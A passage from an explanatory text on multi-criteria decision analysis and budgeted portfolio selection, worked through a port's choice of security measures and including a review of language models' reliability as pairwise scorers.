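This *sensitivity check* shows which uncertain numbers deserve more work. If the port's intelligence officers are confident that the network's share lies between 10% and 30%, the radar stays first and they can stop refining the figure. If they think 50% is possible, a $7 million purchase depends on a number they are still unsure of. A common shortcut is to move each weight up and down by a tenth and report that the ranking didn't change. Here that would raise the network's share only to 22%, which is too small a change to reveal the reversal.

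The estimated effects need the same treatment. At the original likelihoods, even a backup that cut the whole loss from a network attack would score only 20, so there is no need to refine its 60% estimate. The radar's 60% needs more scrutiny, because if the true figure is below 50%, the boats, which cost $2 million less, are the better option.

### Pairwise comparison

Many people find it hard to state weights directly. The *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP), which Thomas Saaty set out in 1980, asks them to compare two things at a time on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely more). Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, give the standard working. Suppose an intelligence officer compares the three routes by likelihood:

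| | Sea | Land | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Land | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Network | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The staff divide each entry by its column total and then average each row. This gives weights of 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, which are close to the port's own.

The officer's answers are slightly inconsistent. If sea is twice as likely as land and land twice as likely as the network, sea should be four times as likely as the network, but he said three. To measure the mismatch, the staff multiply the entries in each row by the three weights, add the products, and divide by the weight of that row. The average of the three results, written λ<sub>max</sub>, would be exactly 3 for perfectly consistent answers, and here it is 3.009. The consistency index is (λ<sub>max</sub> − *n*)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of things compared, which gives 0.0046. Dividing this by 0.58, the average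 index for random answers about three things, gives a *consistency ratio* of 0.008, below the usual limit of 0.1. If the officer had called sea and network equally likely and kept his other answers, the ratio would have been 0.19, and the staff would have had to question him again.

A low ratio shows only that the answers are consistent with each other. If a second officer reversed every judgment, so that the network was three times as likely as the sea, his ratio would also be 0.008, and his weights would put the backup first.

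The full process also compares the options in pairs under each criterion, which adds 45 questions when six measures are compared for each of three routes. Converting verbal judgments into numbers also causes problems. On Saaty's scale a slight preference counts as 3, so if an officer thinks one of two routes is slightly more likely, that route gets three quarters of the weight.

People often fail the consistency test. Han and colleagues had pairs of law students apply the process to legal questions after training by a specialist, and then discarded 12 of the 20 sets of answers as invalid or inconsistent. *Improving AHP consistency through cognitive collaboration with large language models* (2025) says the cause is often a poor grasp of the task rather than bad arithmetic. Some software repairs a matrix automatically by nudging the entries until the ratio falls below 0.1, but *Doc2AHP* (2026)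 warns that this can distort what the expert meant. It is safer to show the officer the three answers that clash and let him decide which one to change.

### Distance to an ideal

*TOPSIS*, the "technique for order of preference by similarity to ideal solution", ranks options by how close they are to an imaginary perfect option. To put the columns on a similar scale, the analyst divides each figure by the square root of the sum of the squares in its column, then multiplies the result by the column's weight. For the sea column, the root is 80.2 and the weight is 0.5, so the radar's figure of 60 becomes 0.5 × 60/80.2 = 0.374.

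The ideal measure has the best entry from every column, and its opposite has the worst. If *d*<sup>+</sup> is the straight-line distance from a measure to the ideal and *d*<sup>−</sup> the distance to the opposite, the measure's closeness is *d*<sup>−</sup>/(*d*<sup>+</sup> + *d*<sup>−</sup>). For the radar this is 0.374/(0.299 + 0.374), or 0.56. The boats get 0.50, the scanners 0.35, the sensors 0.34, the backup 0.31 and the training 0.26.

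The scanners now rank above the sensors, and the training has dropped to last place. The distance calculation squares the figures before adding them, which favours a measure with one large effect over a measure with several modest ones.

### Outranking

Bernard Roy and his colleagues developed *ELECTRE* in France in the 1960s, after running into problems with weighted sums. It compares options in pairs instead of giving each one an overall score. For each pair, the analyst tests the claim that the first option is at least as good as the second. The support for this claim, or *concordance*, is the total weight of the criteria on which it is true. A *veto* blocks the claim if the first option is far behind on any single criterion. The first option *outranks* the second if the support is high enough and there is no veto.

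Suppose the port requires a concordance of at least 0.7 and applies a veto at 50 percentage points. The sensors are better than the scanners at sea and equal on the network, so their concordance is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. On land they are only 10 points behind, too few for a veto, so they outrank the scanners. The radar also has a concordance of 0.7 against the scanners, but it is 50 points behind on land, so the veto prevents it from outranking them.

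After the analyst has compared every pair, the radar and the training are the only measures that no other measure outranks. The radar is better only at sea, which has a weight of 0.5, and the training is better only on the other two routes, which together also have a weight of 0.5, so neither outranks the other. ELECTRE leaves such pairs unranked. Some planners find this unhelpful, but the director can see from it that the choice depends on a judgment she hasn't yet made.

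### When the methods disagree

| Measure | Weighted sum | TOPSIS | ELECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Radar | 1st | 1st | Not outranked |
| B. Boats | 2nd | 2nd | Outranked by A |
| C. Scanners | 4th equal | 3rd | Outranked by E and F |
| D. Backup | 6th | 5th | Outranked by F |
| E. Sensors | 3rd | 4th | Outranked by A, B and F |
| F. Training | 4th equal | 6th | Not outranked |

All three columns use the same estimates and weights. Triantaphyllou and Mann showed in 1989 that calculation alone can't settle which method to trust. They used four methods, including the weighted sum and two forms of AHP, to decide which was best, and repeatedly found that the method they were using ranked one of the others first.

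With some methods, adding an option can also change the order of the existing ones, an effect called *rank reversal*. Suppose a supplier offers the port some older container scanners that cut the loss from a land attack by 45% and do nothing else. They are worse than the scanners already on the list, so adding them should not affect how the other options rank. But under TOPSIS they enlarge the divisor for the land column, which shrinks every figure in it. The closeness of the existing scanners falls from 0.35 to 0.31 and that of the sensors from 0.34 to 0.31, while the backup's rises from 0.31 to 0.32, moving it from fifth place to third.

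AHP can also change the order of existing options when a new one is added, because in its usual form the options' shares under each criterion must add up to 1, and the new option reduces the others' shares unevenly. The port's weighted sum avoids this as long as each measure's score depends only on its own figures. The problem returns if the staff rescale every criterion from the worst to the best option on the list. A project team that pads its list with weak alternatives may therefore change the order of the serious candidates, as well as make its favourite look good by contrast.

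When methods rank the options differently, averaging the rankings only mixes their assumptions. The planner should find the assumption that causes the difference and decide whether it fits the problem. At the port, the rankings differ most on training, because the methods differ on whether strong protection on one route can make up for none on another. The weighted sum allows this fully, while ELECTRE's veto rules it out once the gap reaches 50 points.

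If the director wants the lowest average loss, the weighted sum is the right method, because the figures share a unit and the weights are likelihoods. TOPSIS would rescale the figures unnecessarily. If she can't accept a route with no protection, she should write that down as a limit that the whole set of measures must meet. Others can find and challenge a written limit much more easily than a veto threshold deep in the software's settings.

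### Language models as scorers

Since experts' time is scarce, several groups have tried to replace experts with language models. In 2024 Svoboda and Lande proposed combining GPT-4 with AHP for cybersecurity decisions. Copies of the model acted as "virtual experts" and made the pairwise comparisons. *CritLens* (2026) reviews this and later work and objects that such studies assume the result is good enough to use directly.

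*LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025) used a language model to simulate four kinds of specialist, including a security engineer and a training coordinator, and to weight the features of practice networks for cyber defence. The paper describes the weights as illustrative until real experts confirm them, and says that adding a policy analyst or an auditor would probably change them.

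Newer models can pass the consistency test. *Decision-making approach using large language models in software development projects* reports that comparisons by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all stayed within the 0.1 limit. Passing is a useful minimum, but it doesn't show that the judgments are correct, because an officer who reversed every judgment would also pass.

#### Agreement with experts

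Han and colleagues tested whether the full AHP procedure helps models answer 60 legal questions correctly. With ordinary prompting, four models scored between 68% and 73%. Three did worse under all four versions of AHP, while GPT-4o-mini improved under two and did worse under the other two. Its best score was 81.7%, up from 73.3%, a gain of five questions. In their abstract, they claim a significant improvement in agreement with experts, but these results hardly support that. All four models are small by current standards, so a stronger one might follow the steps more reliably.

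Training on the task seems to help more. *One for All* (2025) used models instead of experts to rate options. As Boresta and colleagues summarise it, untrained models reached only moderate accuracy, while training on examples brought open models close to expert level. This training requires a collection of expert ratings, which a hospital might have but a port that buys coastal radar once in twenty years does not.

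For the strongest recent models, the evidence is less direct. *EuroExec* (2026) tested six systems, including Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on executive decision questions and found that they fell short of human experts. However, the graders marked written answers, and a model that writes weaker advice might still compare two radars well.

#### The order of the question

Boresta and colleagues ran the most thorough test of weights inferred from a model's choices. They gave two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, pairs of plans for an emergency department. Each plan had an average waiting time and a number of weekly opening hours for a minor injuries unit, and a longer wait always went with fewer hours. The models answered as a patient, a physician or an operations manager, and saw every pair in both orders.

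Across the six cases (two models in three roles), the model chose the same plan in both orders for 19% to 61% of pairs. Choosing at random would give about 50%, and five of the six cases were below that because the models tended to choose whichever plan came first. The smaller model preferred a plan with both a longer wait and more opening hours in 6 of 30 trials, always when that plan came first. The larger model never made this mistake, but order still affected its choices when there was a real trade-off. After the researchers allowed for order, the plans' figures clearly helped to predict the model's choice in only two of the six cases.

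Order matters less when one option is clearly better. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) tested small models, including GPT-5.4 mini and nano, on texts that people had already rated, and found order bias mostly in close pairs. It also reports that a model's overall bias poorly predicts how well it ranks. Order bias should therefore be less of a concern for a planner sorting a long list into good and bad options than for one choosing between the top two.

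Even when the model is given the whole list at once, the order of the candidates can affect scores, preferences between pairs and the final ranking (Bito, Ren and He, 2026, *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*). In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found that the order of the criteria can also shift the scores, and that models favour certain positions in the list of possible scores. They found that shuffling this list a few times reduces the error for most models.

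#### Circles, repeats and squeezed scores

When a model compares security measures two at a time, it can rank radar above scanners, scanners above training, and training above radar. No ranking fits all three answers. Six measures form 20 groups of three, of which at most 8 can be circular in this way, so a *coefficient of consistency* of 1 − (circular groups)/8 runs from 0 to 1. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) used this coefficient in *Can LLMs Rank?* to test three small models that ranked homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. They also ran each ranking twice to check repeatability. A Llama model had the fewest circular groups in all four datasets, while a Qwen model gave the most repeatable rankings in all four but had the most circular groups in three. A planner who checks only consistency or only repeatability could pick a model that does badly on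 the other. Neither check would catch a bias that is the same every time.

When models score options one at a time, they tend to give them similar scores. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) describes such scores as skewed and compressed, often towards the middle. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which most ratings of research papers were 6 or 7.

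When a model's scores on one criterion are bunched together, that criterion has less effect on the ranking, even though its assigned weight stays the same. Suppose a model gives every port measure 6 or 7 out of 10 against a sea attack, and anything from 2 to 9 against a network attack. If the director gives the sea scores a weight of 0.5 and the network scores 0.2, the sea scores can separate two measures by at most 0.5 points and the network scores by up to 1.4. The ranking then depends largely on the network scores, although the director gave them less than half the weight of the sea scores.

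#### Teams of models

Designers sometimes give each stakeholder its own agent and let the agents discuss the weights. Boresta and colleagues tried this for the clinic with a Qwen3.5 model of 4 billion parameters, smaller than the two they used for the emergency department. Initially, each agent gave extra weight to the concern that matched its role in all 12 comparisons, and overtime got a higher rating when the clinic was running late. After three rounds of exchanging scores, the role difference remained clear in only three comparisons and was reversed in six. When the agents also exchanged arguments, it remained in one. Averaging the first answers instead narrows the differences but keeps their direction.

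The remaining spread was wide enough to affect decisions. In 10 of 16 cases for the clinic and 5 of 6 for the emergency department, the choice under the average weights differed from the choice that limits the worst result across all plausible weights. The study has no human comparison, so it can't show whether real patients and doctors would have been more consistent.

The port could still use a model as a second scorer. Comparing six measures in pairs, on three routes and in both orders, takes 90 questions, which a model can answer in a few minutes. The staff can treat any answer that changes with the order as "no preference", include some pairs with a known answer, and have an experienced officer score a sample without seeing the model's results. They can't check the weights between people harmed and hours of delay this way, because those weights have no correct value. The director should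 set them herself, and the model may be most useful for presenting the swing-weighting questions to her.

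## Choosing a set instead of the top of the list

A ranking shows which measure to buy if the port buys only one. The director wants several, and the port's owners have raised this year's budget from $10 million to $14 million. The six measures together would cost $25 million.

Going down the weighted-sum ranking and buying whatever still fits the budget does not always give the set with the highest total score. The radar costs $7 million and the boats $5 million, which leaves $2 million. That isn't enough for the sensors, the scanners or the backup, so the port spends it on training. The three scores total 70 (30 + 25 + 15). The boats, scanners, sensors and training also cost $14 million, but their scores total 72. The radar has the highest score of any single measure, but the same $7 million would buy both the scanners and the sensors, which together score 32 against the radar's 30.

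Some planning software ranks options without checking whether the budget covers all the top choices. *Multi-Criteria Selection of Capability-Based Cybersecurity Solutions* (Llansó, Noteboom and McNeil, 2019) describes a tool for protecting computer systems. For each asset and each threat to it, the tool scores the candidate defences on eight weighted criteria and recommends the one with the best score. Cost is one of the criteria, but the tool sets no limit on total spending, so an organisation could receive 200 sensible recommendations and have the money for only 50. Llansó and colleagues wanted a practical method between guesswork and heavy computation, and because they kept it simple, someone still has to fit the list to the budget.

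### The knapsack problem

Mathematicians call this kind of choice a *knapsack problem*, after a hiker who must decide what to pack in a bag that can carry only so much. Number the measures from 1 to *n*. Let *v*<sub>i</sub> be the value of measure *i*, *c*<sub>i</sub> its cost and *B* the budget, and let *x*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the port buys the measure and 0 if it doesn't. The task is to choose the *x*s so as to

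maximise *v*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *v*<sub>n</sub>*x*<sub>n</sub>

while keeping *c*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *c*<sub>n</sub>*x*<sub>n</sub> ≤ *B*.

Six measures make 64 possible sets, including buying nothing. The port can afford 41 of them, and a spreadsheet can check them all.

A quicker method is to buy in order of value per dollar. The training scores 7.5 per $1 million, the sensors 5.7, the boats 5, the radar 4.3, the scanners 3.75 and the backup 3. The port would buy the first three, skip the radar because only $4 million is left, and buy the scanners, which gives the set that scores 72.

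The method doesn't always work so well. It usually finds the best set or comes close when costs and benefits are well known and each cost is small relative to the budget, according to Tate and Thompson (2017) in *Portfolio Selection Challenges in Defense Applications*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The port's measures are expensive relative to its budget. If the budget were $13 million, buying by value per dollar would get the training, the sensors and the boats, for a score of 57, and leave $3 million, too little for any other measure. The best set would be the radar, the sensors and the training, with a score of 62.

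So a cut of $1 million should make the port give up the boats and the scanners and buy the radar after all. Tate and Thompson note the same effect in defence programmes, where a costly system that closes a gap completely may be the right choice when the year's budget is large, and a cheaper one that closes half of it may be right when the budget is small. The director should ask for the best set at several budgets before ruling out the radar.

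Value per dollar is also an inadequate guide when measures use more than one scarce resource. If the boats need 20 trained sailors and the port can hire only 15, the ratio of points to dollars won't show the shortage. The staff can easily account for this in the knapsack problem by adding a limit on sailors that has the same form as the budget limit.

### Overlap and synergy

Adding up scores assumes that each measure is worth the same whatever else the port buys. Tate and Thompson give two army examples where this is wrong. An improved 155 mm artillery gun and an improved shell for it may be worth more together than the sum of their separate values (a *positive synergy*). A new surface-to-surface missile and a new precision bomb may be worth less than the sum of their separate values because they partly do the same job (a *negative synergy*, or overlap).

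The port's measures overlap, so their effects can't simply be added. The radar cuts the loss from a sea attack by 60%, the boats by 50% and the training by 15%, which would add up to an impossible 125%. It is more sensible to assume that each measure removes its usual share of the loss the others leave. The protection on a route is then 1 minus the product of (1 − cut) for every measure in the set. With the boats, sensors and training, the protection at sea is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.85, or about 62%. The staff calculate this for each route and average the results, weighted by the likelihoods of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

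| Procedure | Set | Sum of scores | Sea | Land | Network | Average protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go down the ranking | A, B, F | 70 | 83.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 49.0% |
| Find the highest sum | B, C, E, F | 72 | 61.8% | 74.5% | 15.0% | 56.2% |
| Allow for overlap | B, D, E, F | 69 | 61.8% | 49.0% | 66.0% | 58.8% |

The three procedures produced three different sets from the same estimates. The backup ranked last but is in the best set, because no other option helps the network much. The scanners are left out because they largely repeat what the sensors do on land.

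The overlap formula is also a guess. The radar might help direct the boats, and the pair would then do better at sea than the formula predicts. The staff can check whether this matters before they study it. At these likelihoods, even if the radar and the boats together prevented all loss at sea, the set A, B, F would give an average protection of 57.5%, still below 58.8%.

When an interaction matters, Tate and Thompson suggest treating each combination of measures as a separate option. Three measures that strongly affect each other become seven options (three singles, three pairs and the trio), and experts score each one. Ten such measures would become 1,023 options, so the method suits only the few strongest interactions.

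Defence ministries face further complications that a port mostly avoids. Many of their options come in rival versions. A ministry can't sensibly decide whether to fund a long-range bomber without deciding its range, its stealth and how many to build. Costs can't simply be added up either, because factories have fixed costs and workers get faster with practice. Building 1,000 trucks in five years may cost much less than building them in ten. A set can also carry a risk that goes unnoticed when each option is judged separately. Tate and Thompson cite a review for the Secretary of the Army that blamed the service's poor buying record in the 2000s partly on a failure to balance risk. Any one of the Army's programmes might have been a reasonable bet, but it had backed only those with high risk and high promised returns, and many failed or delivered far less than it expected for the price.

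### What solvers guarantee

*Integer programming* is the standard exact method for problems in which the answers must be whole numbers. One common way to solve them, *branch and bound*, takes only a few lines for the port's sum of scores. The first step is to assume that the port can buy part of a measure. Buying in order of value per dollar, the port would get the training, the sensors, the boats and four sevenths of the radar, for a total of 74.1, which is an upper limit on the score of any set of whole measures.

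The solver then splits the problem in two. Without the radar, the same calculation selects the boats, scanners, sensors and training, all in full, for a score of 72. With the radar, the remaining $7 million buys the training, the sensors and two fifths of the boats, again for a total of 72. So no affordable set scores above 72, and the solver has proved this without checking most of the 41 sets. If the staff had stopped the solver after the first step and already had the 72-point set, they would still have known that no other set could beat it by more than 2.1 points.

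Liesiö, Kee and Malo (2024) note that standard integer programming software can find the best set whenever a set's value is the sum of its members' values. This condition fails when measures overlap. Liesiö (2008) describes a common workaround in *Portfolio Decision Analysis for Robust Project Selection and Resource Allocation*. The analyst adds a dummy project that costs nothing and forces it into every set that contains both overlapping measures. The radar scores 30 alone and the boats score 25, but together they score 40, so their dummy project scores −15. Three overlapping measures on one route need a further correction.

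The proof covers only the formula. Tate and Thompson think the hard parts of defence planning are now describing what a set is worth and how uncertain the inputs are, and that the optimisation software is no longer the weak point.

*Greedy selection* is faster and accounts for overlap. At each step, it selects the measure that adds the most per dollar to what the port already has. It first chooses the training, the sensors and the boats. The last $4 million could buy either the scanners, which would now add 7.7 points, or the backup, which would add 10.2. It chooses the backup, which completes the best set.

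Greedy selection guarantees a minimum result if returns diminish, meaning that a measure never adds more to a set than it would to a smaller set within it. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that when every option costs the same, the greedy set achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. The usual result is much better.

When costs differ, buying by value per dollar can fail badly. For example, a $1 million measure that scores 2 has a better ratio than a $14 million measure that scores 20. If the budget covers either one but not both, the greedy method buys the small one and can no longer afford the large one. A simple fix is to take the better of the greedy set and the best single affordable measure, which guarantees about 32% of the best possible score. Trying every possible starting group of up to three measures and filling up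 greedily from each restores the 63% guarantee, but takes much more computing.

None of these guarantees holds when options have a strong positive synergy. For example, a container scanner and its crew may each add almost nothing alone, so a method that selects one option at a time may select neither.

#### Searching with a simulation

Sometimes no formula can give the value of a set, so it has to be estimated by simulation. *A multi-objective decision support framework for simulation-based security control selection* (Kiesling, Strauß and Stummer, 2012) proposes a design for doing this in computer security but reports no results. The framework would simulate attackers who combine several small break-ins, first against the existing network and then with different sets of safeguards in place. A search program would look for sets that offer a good balance of risk, cost and benefit. Such programs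 typically start with arbitrary sets, keep the better ones, swap a few of their members and try again.

Such a search can find good sets, but it doesn't show how much better an untried set might be. The test results also depend on chance. If a set stops the intruder in 700 of 1,000 runs, its true rate could easily be 3 percentage points higher or lower, so two sets that are 2 points apart may swap ranks when the staff repeat the test. The staff should rerun the leading sets with fresh random draws before choosing.

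There can also be too many possible sets to test. Cote (2010), in *Screening and Sufficiency in Multiobjective Decision Problems with Large Alternative Sets*, studied how US Strategic Command, which was then responsible for military surveillance worldwide, might choose its mix of surveillance assets. The command had seven weighted objectives. Each was divided into the same three methods of collecting intelligence, and each method had three performance measures, so one asset needed 63 assessments. Thirty candidate assets can form more than a billion sets. At one second of simulation each, testing them all would take 34 years.

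Cote proposes removing weak candidates first. Dropping three of the 30 cuts the number of sets by nearly 88%, which would reduce the 34 years to about four. To avoid collecting performance data on every asset, he suggests first screening assets only on whether their design provides a given capability at all. An analyst could then drop an asset if another offers everything it does and more.

Cote himself warns that this screening can remove part of the best set, as it does in the port example. Training is the only measure that helps on all three routes, though only a little, so yes-or-no screening would remove everything else. Screening on the actual percentages would still remove the boats, because the radar is better at sea and equal elsewhere, yet the boats are in the best set because they are cheaper. Screening needs to account for price, and it is safer for removing hopeless candidates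 than for reducing the number of good ones.

### Scores that reward padding

A knapsack calculation assigns a value of zero to every measure the port leaves out. This is correct only if a score of zero means "no better than doing nothing". The port's scores meet this condition because they represent the reduction in loss compared with buying nothing, but many scoring systems don't meet it.

Suppose the budget is $13 million again. The best set is the radar, the sensors and the training, with a total score of 62. The scanners, backup, sensors and training score 59. The staff now decide to add 5 points to any measure that won't disrupt the port's daily work, and all six qualify. The first set rises to 77 and the second to 79, so the program recommends the second. But a measure that the port doesn't buy won't disrupt its work either, so the new points should have made no difference. They changed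 the recommendation only because the second set has more measures in it. The staff can't see this error in the ranking of the six measures, because every score has gone up by the same amount.

Clemen and Smith (2009), in *On the Choice of Baselines in Multiattribute Portfolio Analysis*, found this error in textbooks and published applications. Their main example is an invented firm with eight software projects to choose from and 2,500 days of programmers' time. On the usual scales, which run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), two small projects have weighted scores of 0.38 and 0.28 and together need 750 days. A larger project scores 0.62 and needs 800 days, so the solver picks the two small ones.

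But the worst financial result on the list is a loss of $13,750, and the worst risk rating goes to the projects least likely to reach the market. Skipping a project loses nothing and carries no risk, so it should score 0.26 on the same scales. The method gives it zero, as if skipping the project lost $13,750 and carried the worst risk. After Clemen and Smith subtract 0.26 from every project's score, the pair is worth 0.14 and the larger project 0.36, so the best set includes the larger project instead.

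One of the published cases was a study for the National Reconnaissance Office, the US agency that runs spy satellites. The study's criteria included the chance of finishing on time and the cost of later support. An unstarted project can't run late and needs no support, but the study's method implicitly gave it the worst score on both criteria. Clemen and Smith did not recalculate the agency's choice, so it is unclear whether the error changed it.

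The staff can easily fix this by scoring "don't do it" on every criterion for each option and subtracting the result from the option's own score. They should do this separately for each option, because leaving something undone isn't always harmless. For example, if the port skips repairs to a failing sea wall, the calculation should include the resulting loss.

### Sets that survive uncertain weights

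The calculations so far have used exact likelihoods, which nobody knows. *Preference Programming for Robust Portfolio Modeling and Project Selection* (Liesiö, Mild and Salo, 2007) introduced *robust portfolio modelling*, which starts from statements the planners are willing to make, such as "a sea attack is at least as likely as a land attack" or "this score is between 50 and 60". One set *dominates* another if it is at least as good for every combination of likelihoods and scores that fits those statements, and better for some. The software discards the dominated sets and keeps the rest.

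It then counts how many of the remaining sets contain each option. Liesiö calls an option *core* if it is in all of them, *exterior* if it is in none, and *borderline* if it is in some. The planners can accept the core options and reject the exterior ones straight away. Narrower estimates can only remove sets from the collection, so they won't change either decision. Any further effort should go into the borderline options.

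At first, the port's intelligence officers will say only that the sea is at least as likely a route as land, and land at least as likely as the network. Under the overlap formula, this leaves eight of the 41 sets affordable on the $14 million budget. The officers then agree that the network's share is between 10% and 30%, with sea and land still in the ratio of 5 to 3, which leaves two sets.

| Measure | Sets that include it, order of routes only (of 8) | Sets that include it, narrower range (of 2) |
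|---|---|---|
| A. Radar | 6 | 0 |
| B. Boats | 3 | 2 |
| C. Scanners | 3 | 1 |
| D. Backup | 3 | 1 |
| E. Sensors | 5 | 2 |
| F. Training | 6 | 2 |

The first statement leaves every option undecided. After the second, the boats, sensors and training are core, the radar is exterior, and the officers only have to choose between the scanners and the backup for the last $4 million. The backup is better if a network attack is more than half as likely as a land attack, which here means a network share above about 16%. The officers don't have to agree on an exact share, only on whether they believe it is above or below that figure. If they can't, they know which piece of intelligence to look for.

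The table also shows why the number of sets that include an option is a poor measure of its merit. The radar was in six of the eight sets at first and later in none. Some of those six were never strong candidates. For instance, the set of radar, backup and training is not the best for any likelihoods that fit the officers' first statement. It was kept only because no other single set was better for all of those likelihoods. Fliedner and Liesiö (2016), in *Adjustable robustness for multi-attribute project portfolio selection*, accept that the method can be too cautious for real decisions when many scores are uncertain. They propose limiting how many scores may differ from their most likely values at the same time.

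Whether an option is "core" or "exterior" also depends on everything that the staff held fixed. If the radar and the boats together could prevent all loss at sea, then at a network share of 10% the set A, B, F would give 62.8% protection, against 61.4% for the better of the two remaining sets, and the radar could no longer be ruled out. The staff could ignore this synergy when they had exact likelihoods, but with a range they need to ask the boat crews about it. *Robust Portfolio Modeling with Incomplete Cost Information and Project Interdependencies* (Liesiö, Mild and Salo, 2008) extends the method to cover such interactions and uncertain costs.

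Liesiö reports on a telecommunications company that used the method to choose its products. Staff rated each product's expected profit and risks by email, and where they disagreed, the analysts entered a range rather than an average. The managers then met, looked at which products were core, borderline or exterior, and made the final choice themselves. Liesiö thinks people who knew little mathematics accepted the results because the model was simple and left room for their judgment.

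The company's model also contained the baseline error. Clemen and Smith point out that it implicitly gave every rejected product the marks for "large losses" and a severe risk of miscalculation. This error affects all the sets the software compares, so a product can be core for every allowed weight only because the model makes rejecting it look worse than it is. Liesiö and Punkka (2014) later developed ways to set the value of doing nothing from rough statements of preference, in *Baseline value specification and sensitivity analysis in multiattribute project portfolio selection*. Planners can then treat that value as one more uncertain number.

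## Testing the choice against uncertain futures

The port's best set so far is the boats, the backup, the sensors and the training (B, D, E, F). That result depends on the intelligence officers' estimate that the probability of a network attack is between 10% and 30%. Suppose analysts from two other agencies read the same reports and disagree. One expects an attack by land and the other expects an attack through the network, so the director has three sets of likelihoods.

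| Case | Sea | Land | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea case | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Land case | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Network case | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

### Risk and deep uncertainty

Some probabilities come from records. If crews have opened 10,000 containers at random and found contraband in 100, the port can plan on a rate of about 1% until the smugglers change their habits. Economists often use the word *risk* for situations like this, where the probabilities are good enough to calculate with.

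The port has no such record of attacks. RAND's Paul Davis uses the term *deep uncertainty* when analysts don't know with confidence which model describes the situation, which probabilities apply, or how to value the outcomes. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, also applies the term when experts can't agree on these things. The three agencies disagree about probabilities. They might also disagree about whether sensors deter attackers or merely send them elsewhere, and about how much cargo delay is acceptable for the sake of safety. Better intelligence could settle the first two disputes but not the one about delay.

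Officials also use "risk" in other ways. Davis lists five meanings, including one common in the US government, where moving money from B to A means accepting "more risk" in B. If a minister is told that the navy is accepting risk in minehunting in this sense, it means the navy has moved money away from minehunting, whatever the probability of mines.

### Average, worst case and regret

The staff first calculate how well each affordable set protects the port in each case. The set B, D, E, F prevents 61.75% of the loss from a sea attack, 49% from a land attack and 66% from a network attack. Its average protection in the land case is 0.2 × 61.75 + 0.6 × 49 + 0.2 × 66 = 54.95%. If the port replaces the boats with the scanners (C, D, E, F), the three figures are 23.5%, 74.5% and 66%, and the average in the land case is 62.6%. No other affordable set does better in that case.

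The director can compare the sets in three ways:

- The *expected value* is the average protection across the cases, each counted by its probability. If she thinks the three agencies equally likely to be right, B, D, E, F scores 58.5%, C, D, E, F scores 56.4% and B, C, E, F scores 50.8%.
- The *worst case* is the lowest protection a set gives in any of the cases. She would choose the set whose lowest figure is highest.
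- *Regret* is how far a set falls short of the best affordable set for that case. In the land case the regret of B, D, E, F is 62.6 − 54.95 = 7.65 points, or 7.7 after rounding. The *minimax regret* rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is to choose the set whose largest regret is smallest.

| Set | Sea case | Land case | Network case | Lowest protection | Largest regret |
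|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, D, E, F | 58.8% | 55.0% | 61.8% | 55.0% | 7.7 |
| C, D, E, F | 47.3% | 62.6% | 59.2% | 47.3% | 11.5 |
| B, C, E, F | 56.2% | 60.1% | 36.3% | 36.3% | 25.5 |
| A, B, F | 49.0% | 28.6% | 28.6% | 28.6% | 34.0 |

The set B, D, E, F comes first by all three measures, not only among these four sets but among all 41 affordable ones. The agencies can therefore agree on what to buy even if they still disagree about the threat. Planners don't usually find one set that comes first by every measure, and each of the three measures can mislead.

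An expected value can hide how much depends on the probabilities. In the sea case, B, D, E, F is only 2.6 points better than B, C, E, F, so a director who saw only that column might treat the two as equal and choose by the supplier's delivery date. In the network case, the gap is 25.5 points. Averaging the three cases also hides the agencies' disagreement, because it gives the same answer as a single compromise estimate of about 0.30 for sea, 0.37 for land and 0.33 for the network, which none of the agencies believes. Expected value works best for repeated choices with good records, such as which containers to open, because bad luck on one day tends to even out over a year.

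Comparing sets by their worst case can let a single scenario that no set handles well decide the result. Suppose the staff add a drone attack that none of the equipment would stop, though trained guards would cut the loss by 15%. Every set that includes training now has a worst case of a 15% reduction in loss. Training alone, at $2 million, therefore ties with the $14 million set, which protects the port far better against everything else.

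Regret avoids that problem because all the sets with training have zero regret in the drone case, so their order stays the same. But even these sets lose 85% of what an attack could destroy in that case. Popper warns that a plan with no regret may still have a bad outcome, because regret only compares the available plans with each other. The director should also look at the protection figures, and ask for new options if the best set isn't good enough.

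Ben-Haim (2015), in *Dealing with uncertainty in strategic decision-making*, recommends a different rule, in which the planner names the goals that must be met and chooses the plan that meets them over the widest range of surprise. Suppose the director insists on at least 50% protection and starts from the sea case. The set B, C, E, F fails once the network's share rises from 20% to about 32%, with sea and land still in the ratio of 5 to 3. B, D, E, F is weakest on land, and it fails only if the land share rises from 30% to about 93%. The rule needs a starting estimate and a minimum, but no list of scenarios. If the director asked for 60%, no affordable set would meet the goal even at the starting estimate.

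### Robust decision making

RAND researchers developed *robust decision making*, an iterative method for problems with far more than three possible futures. They start with candidate plans and look for the conditions in which each one fails, so the experts don't have to agree on a forecast first. Popper calls a plan robust if it performs well, compared with the alternatives, over a wide variety of plausible futures.

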